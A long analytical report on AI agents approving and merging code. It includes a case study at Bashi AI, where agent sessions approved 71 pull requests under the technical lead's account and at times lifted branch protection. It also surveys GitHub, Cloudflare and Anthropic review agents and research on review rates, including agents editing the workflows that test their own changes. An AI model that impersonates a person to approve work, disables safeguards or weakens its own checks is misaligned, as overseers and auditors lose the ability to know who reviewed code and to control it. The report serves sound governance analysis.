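| 1339 | No | 17:17:34 | 11 min 19 s after the merge |
| 1338 | No | 17:17:45 | 10 min 55 s after the merge |
| 1337 (into main) | Yes | 18:06:44 | 39 s before the merge |

When the command merged pull request 1345 into the branch below, that branch received a new commit, which became the head commit of pull request 1344. The engineer had approved the earlier head. Nine seconds later the command merged 1344 anyway, which changed the head of 1343, and so on down the chain. In total, six pull requests were merged on approvals for older revisions. Their tests started between 8 and 11 minutes after the merge, too late to block it, and all six passed.

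GitHub allowed this because the branches had no protection. On main, it behaved differently. The fold had also changed the head of number 1337, so GitHub dismissed the engineer's approval. The engineer approved the new version at 17:51:59, `test` ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, and the merge followed 14 seconds later. (The check took only 25 seconds because it reports on a set of longer jobs that must finish first.)

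The combined change had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. Testing and approving it as a whole at the point of entry is a reasonable design, arguably better than approving eight pieces, since only the whole ever reaches users. It is unclear how closely the engineer looked the second time. A reviewer who had approved every part within the past hour could easily assume that the combined change needed no fresh reading. E1 told Manji that reapproving after an update that leaves the diff unchanged takes "close to zero effort".

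After 27 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 non-bot pull requests to the protected branches. In 29 cases the only new commit brought the branch up to date with main, in 51 somebody had rewritten the branch's history, and in 26 there was new work on top of the approved version. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. The setting worked as intended, but in at least a quarter of cases it required a new approval when the author had probably added nothing of substance, which can teach reviewers to approve without looking.

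### Violations, exceptions and events outside the rule

Not all of these incidents broke the company's rule. Judged against the control as Bashi AI defined it, they fall out as follows:

| Event | Merges | Standing under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August, research worker | 2 | Before the rule bound administrators, though against the worker's instructions |
| 25 September, protection suspended | 9 | Manji counts this period as before the control |
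| 29 September, required approvals set to zero | 1 | Violation |
| From 30 September, protection lifted for each merge | 16 | Violations, under a recorded emergency change |
| 3 to 16 October, approvals that sessions submitted | 71 | Complied |
| 14 October, stack merged on outdated approvals | 6 | Outside the rule, which covered only main and production |

The four merges with false test results are among those that failed the gate test during the security repair, so they do not need their own row.

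The classification is fair on its own terms, but the company set the boundary and the lead judged the cases. The nine merges of 25 September are the most debatable, because the rule had applied to administrators for an hour before a session removed it. The largest group in the table, the 71 approvals, met every condition of the rule that GitHub can check, but may not have involved the second person the rule was meant to guarantee.

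### Remedies and how far anyone has tried them

Manji ends with a checklist of eight measures. Only one was in place during the study.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own identity, require approval from a code owner who is a person, and let only people change protection | Proposed |
| Require someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push | Proposed |
| Put the session's identifier in every review and merge message | Proposed |
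| Decide which branches the rule covers, including working branches if their merges must count as evidence | Proposed |
| Make merge scripts read the named check on the head commit | In place since the false results of 1 October |
| Run the gate test on a schedule and report results for each branch | Run once, for the study |
| Log every change to protection, with its author and reason | Proposed |
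| Ask reviewers regularly what they read and what they rely on | Proposed, after one survey of two engineers |

The first measure provides most of the protection, and its parts depend on one another. A separate identity would make an agent's approval recognisable, but the approval could still count. Requiring approval from a code owner prevents this only if all the code owners are people and agent sessions cannot log in as any of them. If Bashi AI had named the lead as a code owner in October and changed nothing else, all 71 approvals would have satisfied the stricter rule.

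Reserving approval for people seems to require little extra work here. There were 71 pull requests in two weeks, or about five a day, and the two engineers could have divided them, since each could approve the other's. They approved each other's pull requests only seven times. The same rule would require far more work at a company that merges thousands of changes a day.

The last-push rule would have helped less. When an engineer pushes a change and a session approves it as the lead, the two accounts differ, so the rule is satisfied. It might have blocked approvals made just after the merge script had updated the branch through the lead's account, but Manji has not tested whether GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs review. GitHub closes a related loophole for its own coding agent. The approval of the person who requested the change does not count towards the required number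 of approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, but that rule does not apply to agents that work under a person's login.

Because the agent writes the review text, a session identifier in that text is limited as evidence, and so is a note that a person made the decision. Manji argues that such a record is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent cannot use.

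Extending protection to working branches is easy, because one GitHub rule can cover every branch whose name matches a pattern. For the stack of 14 October, though, each merge would have cancelled the next approval, and someone would have had to approve six of the pull requests again for code that nobody intended to release separately. A team that properly tests and reviews the combined change can reasonably decide not to protect its working branches.

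Three days after the study's cutoff, agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead's account, working branches were unprotected and the last-push rule was off. The company plans to adopt the first four measures before its audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description it gives the auditor.

### One company, described by the person who ran the agents

The strongest parts of the study rest on GitHub's timestamps and commit identifiers, which the lead could not easily have altered. Other parts depend much more on the lead, who directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to write down and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. Claude, the model behind the agents under study, helped with the data analysis and the drafting. Manji reports checking every figure and acknowledges that an engineer re-running the gate test would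 be a stronger check. The code and transcripts are confidential, so outsiders will be able to inspect the scripts and totals but not repeat the matching.

The setting was also unusual, with a team of three working in a repository less than three months old, and the period of full enforcement lasted only two weeks. The 27% applies only to Bashi AI and is not an estimate of how common such approvals are at other companies. The study has no figures on reverts or defects, so there is no way to tell from it whether the 71 changes were any worse than the rest.

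No auditor has yet assessed the evidence. Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached production, which by the cutoff included 43 of the 71, and to treat their approvals as the technical lead's. The sample would not include the six merges from the stack. For the merges made during the security repair, an auditor would probably distinguish the 13 on protected branches that were approved afterwards from the 4 that never were.

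## GitHub, Cloudflare and Anthropic: whether an agent's approval counts

At Bashi AI, the agents' approvals counted because they came from a person's account. When an agent reviews under its own name, the organisation has to decide openly whether its approval is enough to merge a change. GitHub lets administrators decide, and by default an agent's approval is not enough. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, has built a review system that approves and blocks changes. In March 2026, Anthropic ruled out approvals by its review agents, then in November it offered customers an agent that approves changes.

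### GitHub: off until an administrator turns it on

GitHub sells a coding agent and a code reviewer, both under the name Copilot. The coding agent takes a task from a person, opens a pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). Since August 2025 it has acted on comments only if they mention `@copilot` and come from someone with write access to the repository. Reviewers can therefore discuss the change without the agent acting on their remarks.

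The approval of the person who gave the agent its task does not count towards the required number, so a colleague has had to approve the change instead. A second agent can now take that colleague's place. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced two changes. Every Copilot review now states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve, which has no effect on merging. Separately, administrators can let Copilot submit a real approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and three levels of administrator control it:

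- *Enterprise administrators* can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation.
- *Organisation administrators* can turn them on or off for all repositories, enable them for particular ones, or leave the choice to repository administrators.
- *Repository administrators* can turn them on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

The path setting lets a team start with files such as documentation. The effect also depends on how many approvals the branch requires. If it requires one, Copilot's approval can replace the only human reviewer. If it requires two, the number of people who must review the change falls from two to one. A team that wants to keep two human reviewers would have to raise the requirement to three or add a separate rule, such as approval by code owners.

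Five days before that announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent. The reviews had not covered these pull requests because no licensed person had written them, which left GitHub with nobody to charge. GitHub now bills the organisation if a policy allows this. The September announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote. Under the rules as announced, approval by the person who requested a change therefore does not count, but approval by an agent from the same product family as the one that wrote it may.

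GitHub says new commits cancel Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". But new commits cancel a person's approval only if the repository has the relevant setting switched on, so it is unclear whether Copilot's approval depends on that setting too. An administrator should test this before relying on the cancellation.

After a cancelled approval, the author can ask Copilot to review again. Ordinary work requires this, but it also gives a persistent author repeated chances to get a bad change approved. Suppose Copilot has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad change, and that each review is independent. An author who gets 20 reviews by making trivial edits and asking again has a 64% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰). A human reviewer would probably become suspicious long before the twentieth request. A team could guard against this by sending a change to a person once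 Copilot has declined to approve it.

### Cloudflare: specialised reviewers under a coordinator

Cloudflare's engineers often waited hours for a first review. The company tried several commercial AI reviewers and found them too inflexible. It then gave a language model the diff and a simple prompt. The model produced vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that replaced these attempts.

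When a Cloudflare engineer opens a merge request in GitLab, the system starts a coordinator, which is a language-model agent. The coordinator launches up to seven specialised reviewers, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and compliance with Cloudflare's internal engineering rules. Each has its own instructions and works in its own session. When they finish, the coordinator removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment.

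The system approves code it classifies as clean and blocks the merge if it finds a serious problem or a security hole. Cloudflare says it has run the system on tens of thousands of merge requests and that it flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy". The company also calls the result an "initial pass", which suggests that people still review at least some changes afterwards.

When Cloudflare's system wrongly blocks a change, the engineer who wants to merge it has every reason to complain, so the company will hear about the error. The author of a wrongly approved change is pleased and doesn't complain. A company that judges such a system by its engineers' reports will therefore learn much more about false alarms than about missed bugs.

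Unlike Vercel's classifier, Cloudflare's reviewers can open source files and search the codebase, so they can detect, for instance, that a renamed function still has callers elsewhere. But they also read more text that somebody could have planted to influence them. The coordinator neither sees nor controls which tools they use. The published code appears to clean the environment variables before it starts the agents, which is sensible because build systems often keep credentials there.

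Cloudflare's review stops if it cannot connect to GitLab. If an early step such as fetching a template fails, the review continues without the template. Stopping for every small fault would make engineers wait needlessly. However, if the missing piece contained instructions that a reviewer needed, the review would be weaker and could still end in an approval. Cloudflare can also change each reviewer's model remotely, which helps when a provider has an outage, but the code's history will not show the change. The company records traces of the reviews, which its engineers can check.

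### Anthropic: from comments to approvals

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (9 March 2026) introduced a reviewer that the company was already running on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what remains by severity. They then leave an overview comment and notes on particular lines. Anthropic said the product "won't approve PRs" and called approval "still a human call".

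Anthropic's figures for its own use are these:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, before | 16% |
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, after | 54% |
| Changes of over 1,000 lines with findings | 84%, with 7.5 findings on average |
| Changes of under 50 lines with findings | 31%, with 0.5 findings on average |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | under 1% |
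| Average time per review | about 20 minutes |
| Average price per review | $15–25 |

The last measure probably overstates the agents' accuracy, since engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and it excludes bugs the agents missed. In one example, the agents flagged a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught it alone. A threshold that exempts small changes from review would have let this one through.

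An Anthropic review costs roughly 280 to 460 times as much as one of Vercel's 5.4-cent assessments. But Vercel's model only determines whether a person must review a change, while Anthropic's agents look for bugs.

In June, Anthropic gave a better indication of how much its automated reviewer misses. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic analyzed past incidents on claude.ai and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain for a second reviewer. As the only reviewer, it would have let about two-thirds of them reach users, along with any other bugs that people had caught and it would have missed.

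Anthropic still used human approval in at least some of its fastest work. During a two-week sprint in August, engineers merged more than 3,000 changes, an average of more than 200 a day, to speed up claude.ai and the desktop app, with Claude writing the fixes. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that people approved every change and that Anthropic counted no customer-facing incident or rollback. The report gives no indication of how long people spent on each change.

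### What Claude Ship may do

CNA's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster* dates the launch of Claude Ship to 23 November 2026. The product combines the existing Code Review with two new agents, both in beta, and a command for developers. Some reports describe it as deciding what gets merged, but its parts have different powers:

| Part | What it does | Can it approve? | Can it merge? |
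|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | Looks for bugs and comments | No | No |
| PR Steward | Fixes failing tests, merge conflicts and points from reviewers | No | No |
| Claude Approvals | Applies the team's approval policy | Yes, where the policy allows it | No, but its approval can trigger GitHub's auto-merge |
| `/ship` command | Pushes a change, opens a pull request and deals with feedback | No | Only as far as the developer's permissions and the branch rules allow |

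Claude Approvals thus reverses the March position. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), Anthropic's documentation confirms that if a team has a suitable policy and uses auto-merge, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it. Anthropic had already separated merging from approval in an earlier feature. Its post *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes an option for developers to have Claude attempt the merge as well as fix failing tests.

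The approval policy is a plain-language file in the repository. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) explains that the policy can rely on Code Review's findings or on the team's own written categories of change. Claude Approvals becomes active once a connected repository has such a file on its default branch, unless an administrator disables it. Keeping the policy in a file makes the threshold easy to read and gives it a revision history, but it also lets someone relax the threshold with a pull request. The team should require a person to approve changes to the policy file, or an agent might approve a change that widens its own authority.

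Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode and later configure branch protection to require Claude's approval. Whether this makes review stricter depends on whether the branch also requires a person's approval. If it does, adding Claude's can only make merging harder. If it doesn't, Claude's approval replaces the person's. A team with either setup could truthfully say that Claude must approve every change.

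ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". It also reports Anthropic's argument for automating approval, that a team can easily have a person approve every change when people write the code but falls behind when agents write it. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that were reverted fell by more than 40%.

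The Tech Portal notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked those figures. The total number of reverts may also have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process on that team, so the improvement does not show how much automatic approval contributed. More AI-written code does not necessarily lower the revert rate either. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that one company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, while incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

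### Thirty thousand merges a day

Review is under the most pressure in Anthropic's main repository. Anthropic's October 2026 post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* describes how the company replaced Git there with its own system, Scion. Merges had risen from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, as GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) also reports. That is about one merge every three seconds. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour days.

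The tests had to change as well. If the tests in an ordinary merge queue take ten minutes, about 208 changes arrive during each run at 30,000 merges a day. If 1% of changes fail, there is only a 12% chance that all 208 pass. Each failure forces the queue to retest the changes it had already tested together with the faulty one.

@IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a Japanese summary of the post, reports that queues that lock the whole repository no longer work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment. When changes turn out to conflict, Claude repairs them. Scion can restrict access to individual directories, and Anthropic's review tool can distinguish comment-only edits from changes to sensitive logic. These features would allow different review thresholds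 within the same repository.

The post clearly describes human review only for the seven-person team that built Scion. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the team as writing that its members still review every change request for that system, but examine "the intent of the change" and no longer read every line. This does not establish that a person reviews all of the company's 30,000 daily merges.

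Reviewing intent means asking whether the change should exist and whether its design suits the system. The team found this useful because engineers often had to tell Claude "no". Claude sometimes broke a basic constraint of the system to follow a familiar pattern, or added complicated protection against problems that might never arise. A reviewer who checks each line for bugs could miss both, since every line may work. But reviewing intent does not reveal a wrong comparison sign or a missing access check. To catch many of these errors, the team relies on extensive automated tests, including simulations and fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input to see whether it breaks.

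### When similar models write and review

An AI reviewer has advantages over a tired colleague. It is available at any hour, applies the same written policy to every change, and can read a 1,000-line diff to the end. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that people cannot keep up with reading every line once agents write most of the code, so either a queue builds up or code ships with too little review. That argument is hard to dispute at 30,000 merges a day.

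The main objection is that a reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the author. If similar models write and review the code, they may share a false belief about how a library works or overlook the same kind of security hole. An invented example shows why this matters. Of 1,000 faulty changes, 800 have ordinary faults that an AI reviewer catches 90% of the time. The other 200 stem from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the author, so it catches only 10% of them. Overall it catches 74%, and 26% get through. Anyone who treated further reviews as independent would expect each one to let through 26% of what remained:

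| AI reviews | Ordinary faults left | Shared faults left | Total left | Total expected if reviews were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 | 260 | 260 |
| 2 | 8 | 162 | 170 | 68 |
| 3 | 1 | 146 | 147 | 18 |
| 7 | 0 | 96 | 96 | fewer than 1 |

After the first review, most of the remaining faults are of the shared kind, which further reviews of the same type rarely catch. A person who caught more than about 35% of the 260 faults the first reviewer missed would do better than a second AI reviewer. This assumes the person looks for faults and does not just trust the first review.

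The seven reviews in the table repeat the same check, whereas Cloudflare's specialist reviewers look for different things. A security reviewer may catch a problem that a documentation reviewer would not look for. Dividing the work reduces overlap, but it cannot remove a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share. Cloudflare can assign different models to different reviewers, which might help more if those models came from different developers.

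By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to HotHardware, and Anthropic's reviewer was already commenting on over half of pull requests in March, so it almost certainly finds faults in Claude's own code. The same model can plausibly do both jobs because the reviewer starts fresh and has instructions to look for problems, while the author was trying to finish a task. But the Scion engineers objected to habits of design, and a reviewer with the same habits might well approve of them.

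The retrospective analysis of incidents suggests that Claude catches some bugs that people miss, which is an argument for using both, but it does not settle the matter either. Some of the bugs may date from a time when people wrote most of the code, so the analysis may partly have tested how well Claude reviews human work. A more direct test would plant known faults in changes written by Claude, including mistakes Claude tends to make, and compare how many of each kind Claude, a model from another developer and a person find.

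Shared instructions can add to the overlap. Anthropic puts its security guidelines in files that its coding agents read, and updates the relevant file when an agent discovers a new class of bug. This prevents the same bug from recurring. But if the reviewing agent reads the same files, neither author nor reviewer is warned about anything the files omit.

Consistency has a similar drawback. Human reviewers differ, so an attacker cannot be sure who will review a change or what that person will notice. When one model reviews everything under one policy, an attacker who finds a type of change that the model wrongly approves can keep submitting changes of that type until someone changes the model or the policy.

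Charlie Labs, which sells coding agents, warns its customers that keeping a person in the process also requires preventing agents from using that person's login.

### Whether a later gate can replace an earlier one

Anthropic moved tests from before the merge to before deployment, and there are good reasons to do so. A faulty change on the main branch harms no customer until the company deploys it. The combined code is also closer to what customers will use.

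Finding the fault then takes more work. If a company deployed once an hour, each deployment would contain about 1,250 of the 30,000 daily changes. An automated search could test the version halfway through the list, discard the half without the fault and repeat, finding a single faulty change in at most 11 rounds. An unreliable test or a combination of faulty changes would lengthen the search, and other agents would be building on the faulty code in the meantime.

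Tests before deployment do not do everything that review before merging does. At Amazon Q, malicious code reached the main branch four days before its release, and no later check stopped it. A company that moves its check from before merging to before deployment therefore has to decide what the new check should catch. If the earlier review included a person who could recognise a pointless or malicious change, tests of whether the product works will not replace that person. They would also not satisfy SLSA's Level 4, which requires two people to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch.

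Releasing changes gradually can reduce the harm from faulty code that gets merged. In Anthropic's August sprint, engineers put risky changes behind feature flags, switches that keep merged code inactive until someone turns it on, and released the riskiest changes to employees first. They added nearly 200 flags in two weeks and removed more than half by the end. A team can then catch a fault while it affects few people, but somebody still has to notice it. Anthropic also has Claude monitor the health of individual components and report in Slack, according to @IT.

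Some code runs without a separate deployment after the merge. Test jobs run newly merged code immediately, and Anthropic's research jobs also check out code from the main repository. If such a job takes the newest version, a malicious change could use the job's credentials before the post-merge tests finish. To prevent this, Anthropic would need to keep credentials out of the test jobs and have its research jobs take only versions that have already passed the tests.

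## How much human review agent-written changes receive, and what it catches

Companies that let agents approve changes often argue that human review was already weaker than it looked. Researchers have measured parts of it by counting reviews in public projects, following one company while its output doubled, and giving people faulty code to check. When a faulty change gets through, it may have had no review, an unrecorded review, or a recorded review that missed the fault. A stricter rule can prevent missing reviews and better logs can reveal unrecorded ones, but neither helps reviewers notice faults in the code they read.

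### Reviews on the public record

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. All were in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They compared these with pull requests by people from some of the same repositories, after removing 1,044 (about 16%) that the dataset labelled as human but bots or agents had created.

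| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Review by both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Across all repositories, people visibly took part in only 15.9% of the agents' pull requests. In the shared repositories, they took part about equally often whether an agent (30.1%) or a person (30.8%) had written the change, so the low overall figure doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect agents' work. The figure is low because of the other repositories, which supplied about 24,000 of the agents' pull requests and where people visibly took part in only 10%. Many of those projects may have a single active maintainer, with no colleague to ask for a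 review.

In the shared repositories, people participated equally in pull requests by agents and by people, but they discussed the agents' pull requests less. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and a smaller number of commands to other automation, people left 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by people.

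These numbers may overstate the gap in scrutiny. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by searching for an agent's name near a verb such as "fix" or "run". A comment telling the agent to fix a bug could therefore count as an instruction even if the reviewer found the bug by reading the code carefully. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which are weak evidence of how closely anyone read the code. The comparison also doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

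The 61.4% of pull requests with no recorded review may include some that a person did review, because Duma and colleagues classified every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved it. At Vercel, reviewers approved over half of pull requests without a comment, so the number misclassified could be large. Some of the pull requests counted as unreviewed were also never merged, so they added no unread code to the project.

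### Who starts the work and who merges it

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) used almost the same sample to work out who starts, approves and merges agents' pull requests. They kept the 29,585 pull requests with a complete history, most of them from the middle of 2025. They treated the account that made the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the pull request as the approver. They counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot", "devin" or "claude".

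Agents' accounts started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people's accounts started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People's accounts performed nearly all the merges in both groups. Automation performed 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total, and in 33 of those a person had reviewed the change before a bot merged it.

The other 21 were merged with no recorded review. A person may have switched on auto-merge for them, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 out of 29,585 (0.07%) as an upper limit on how often agents had the authority to merge on their own. That limit applies only to agents acting under their own names. At Bashi AI, agent sessions performed almost all the merges through the technical lead's account, and this method would have counted those merges as human.

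A person can merge a pull request without reviewing it. About 76.5% of pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went straight to a merge with no recorded review. In those cases, the developer may have reviewed the code in the coding tool before opening the pull request, or may have merged it unread.

With Copilot, 90.3% of pull requests entered the review stage. But a pull request enters that stage as soon as a review is requested, and Copilot's coding agent makes that request itself, so the figure may reflect Copilot's defaults more than how many people responded. When Chung and Hassan looked only at 34 repositories that used both groups of tools, the difference in who started the work remained, but the difference in review partly reversed. As in the comparison by Duma and colleagues, the project seems to matter at least as much as the tool.

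### From odds to probability

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, report that agent identity had a much larger effect. They studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, taken from AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, a dataset that also includes changes by people. They removed bot messages and authors' comments on their own work, and counted the rest as review.

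Soualhi and Suleiman examined 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from external contributors, who could not write to the repository themselves. Of the changes by people, 82.7% received a review, compared with 63.6% of the changes by agents. After adjusting for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the project's popularity, they found that the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for changes by agents.

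This does not mean that agents' changes received 63.7% fewer reviews. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, and the conversion takes three steps:

1. The odds of review for a person's change are 0.827 / 0.173 = 4.78, or nearly five reviewed changes for every unreviewed one.
2. A reduction of 63.7% leaves 36.3% of those odds, so the odds for an agent's change are 4.78 × 0.363 = 1.735.
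3. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives 1.735 / 2.735 = 63.4%.

Out of 100 changes, then, about 63 would receive a review instead of 83, and the number without one would roughly double, from 17 to 37. The study's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a review rate between 58% and 68%. The size of the drop also depends on the starting rate. If people's changes had a 50% chance of review, the same odds ratio would give agent-written changes a 27% chance.

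The gap is probably real in this sample, but it has several possible explanations besides carelessness about agents' changes. The sample contains only merged changes, so it leaves out reviews that ended in rejection. If maintainers review 80 of 100 agent changes, reject 40 of those, and merge the 20 they didn't review, only 40 of the 60 merged changes (67%) will have been reviewed, compared with 80% of all the changes submitted. Earlier research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, so the missing rejections could account for part of the gap.

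An agent's account may also look external when a maintainer gave the agent its task. That maintainer might have followed the work closely and merged it without comment. Soualhi and Suleiman meant the restriction to external contributors to exclude maintainers who use agents to speed up their own changes, but this works only if the account that opened a pull request identifies who was behind it.

The effect did not appear inside one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored requests were about as likely to receive a human review and received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Colleagues who know who submitted a change may treat it differently from strangers who see only an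 agent's name.

Reviewers' opinions of AI use do not obviously explain the gap among external contributors. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling reviewers that a coder had used AI did not measurably change their ratings of the coder's competence or laziness, or of the code's effectiveness. The author's seniority did affect their judgement. The experiment had no formal check that participants noticed the AI label, though reviewers of labelled code mentioned AI more often in their written comments (28 of 238, compared with 7 of 236). Participants had also already agreed to review the code, whereas the gap among external contributors concerns whether anyone reviewed it.

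### Changes that edit their own checks

Soualhi and Suleiman were mainly interested in pull requests that modify both application code and the files that control testing and deployment. These make up about 4.5% of agents' merged changes. They matched each one with a change to application code alone that came from the same agent, used the same family of programming languages and touched a similar number of application files. The table gives the share that merged with no recorded review or comment from another person:

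| | Application code only | Application code and deployment files |
|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |

The datasets disagree about whether agents' changes get more or less scrutiny when they touch deployment files. The increase in MOSAIC-3M is based on only 80 pairs and could be chance. The low rate of review is more worrying than this disagreement, since in both datasets roughly half of agents' changes to deployment files merged without a recorded review, typically within about half an hour. Reviewed changes took a median of 16 hours to merge in one dataset and 50 in the other. Reviewers probably caused some of that delay, but difficult changes are also more likely to be reviewed.

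About three-quarters of the changes touched the workflows that build, test or deploy the code. These workflows can include the tests meant to check the change itself. At the online shop, an agent might change the rounding code and, in the same pull request, set the invoice tests to run only at night. GitHub accepts a skipped required check, so the pull request would look ready to merge even though no test had run on the new rounding code.

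An invented example shows how much this weakens a pass. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty, and correct changes always pass.

| Share of faulty changes the tests catch | Changes that pass | Faulty changes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| 20%, after an edit that weakens the tests | 980 | 80 (8.2%) |
| None, after an edit that disables them | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

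In the last row, a pass is no evidence that a change is correct, because a faulty change is just as likely to pass. Many workflow edits are harmless, although Soualhi and Suleiman write as though every one had this effect, and checks that the pull request leaves alone still provide evidence. But a reviewer who sees only the green check cannot tell whether it is evidence in a given case.

Soualhi and Suleiman's argument concerns workflow files, but it also applies to tests. If an agent miscalculates a total and changes the test to expect the wrong total, the test passes. A team can't forbid such edits, because a deliberate change in behaviour often requires new expected values. It can instead run the old tests on the new code and have a person examine each one that fails. For workflow files, they recommend assigning code owners, disabling auto-merge, and requiring approval from at least one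 person other than the author.

### Twice the output and the same reviewers

The public datasets mostly cover 2025 and cannot show what happens to review as a company's output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

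| | Early 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 to 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Total pull requests | 3.1 times |
| People acting as reviewers | 1.5 times |
| Pull requests per reviewer | about 2 times |

Over roughly the same period, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

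People reviewed more pull requests after the target, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the target, people reviewed 89 and left 11 without human review. If the later percentages apply to 3.1 times the volume, they then reviewed 211, more than twice as many, and left 99 without human review, nine times as many. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to 65.

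The depth of review did not keep up. Throughout the period, the median reviewer left written comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully, but with twice as many approvals they had less time for each unless they gave up other work. Some changes also went unreviewed by policy, because late in the period the company began approving some pull requests automatically.

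The revert rate was stable, and the researchers also found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they had no data on defects or outages, so they could not tell whether the additional unreviewed changes would cause problems later.

### Confident people and silent defects

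Even with enough reviewers, a company still needs them to notice the faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do, using 36 participants who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the supplied checks to fail in another two, and introduced a silent defect, a mistake that the checks did not catch, in the last two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

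Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so reviewers' confidence would have been a poor way to identify bad approvals.

Most participants did not just trust the checks. The researchers traced how far they got:

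| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
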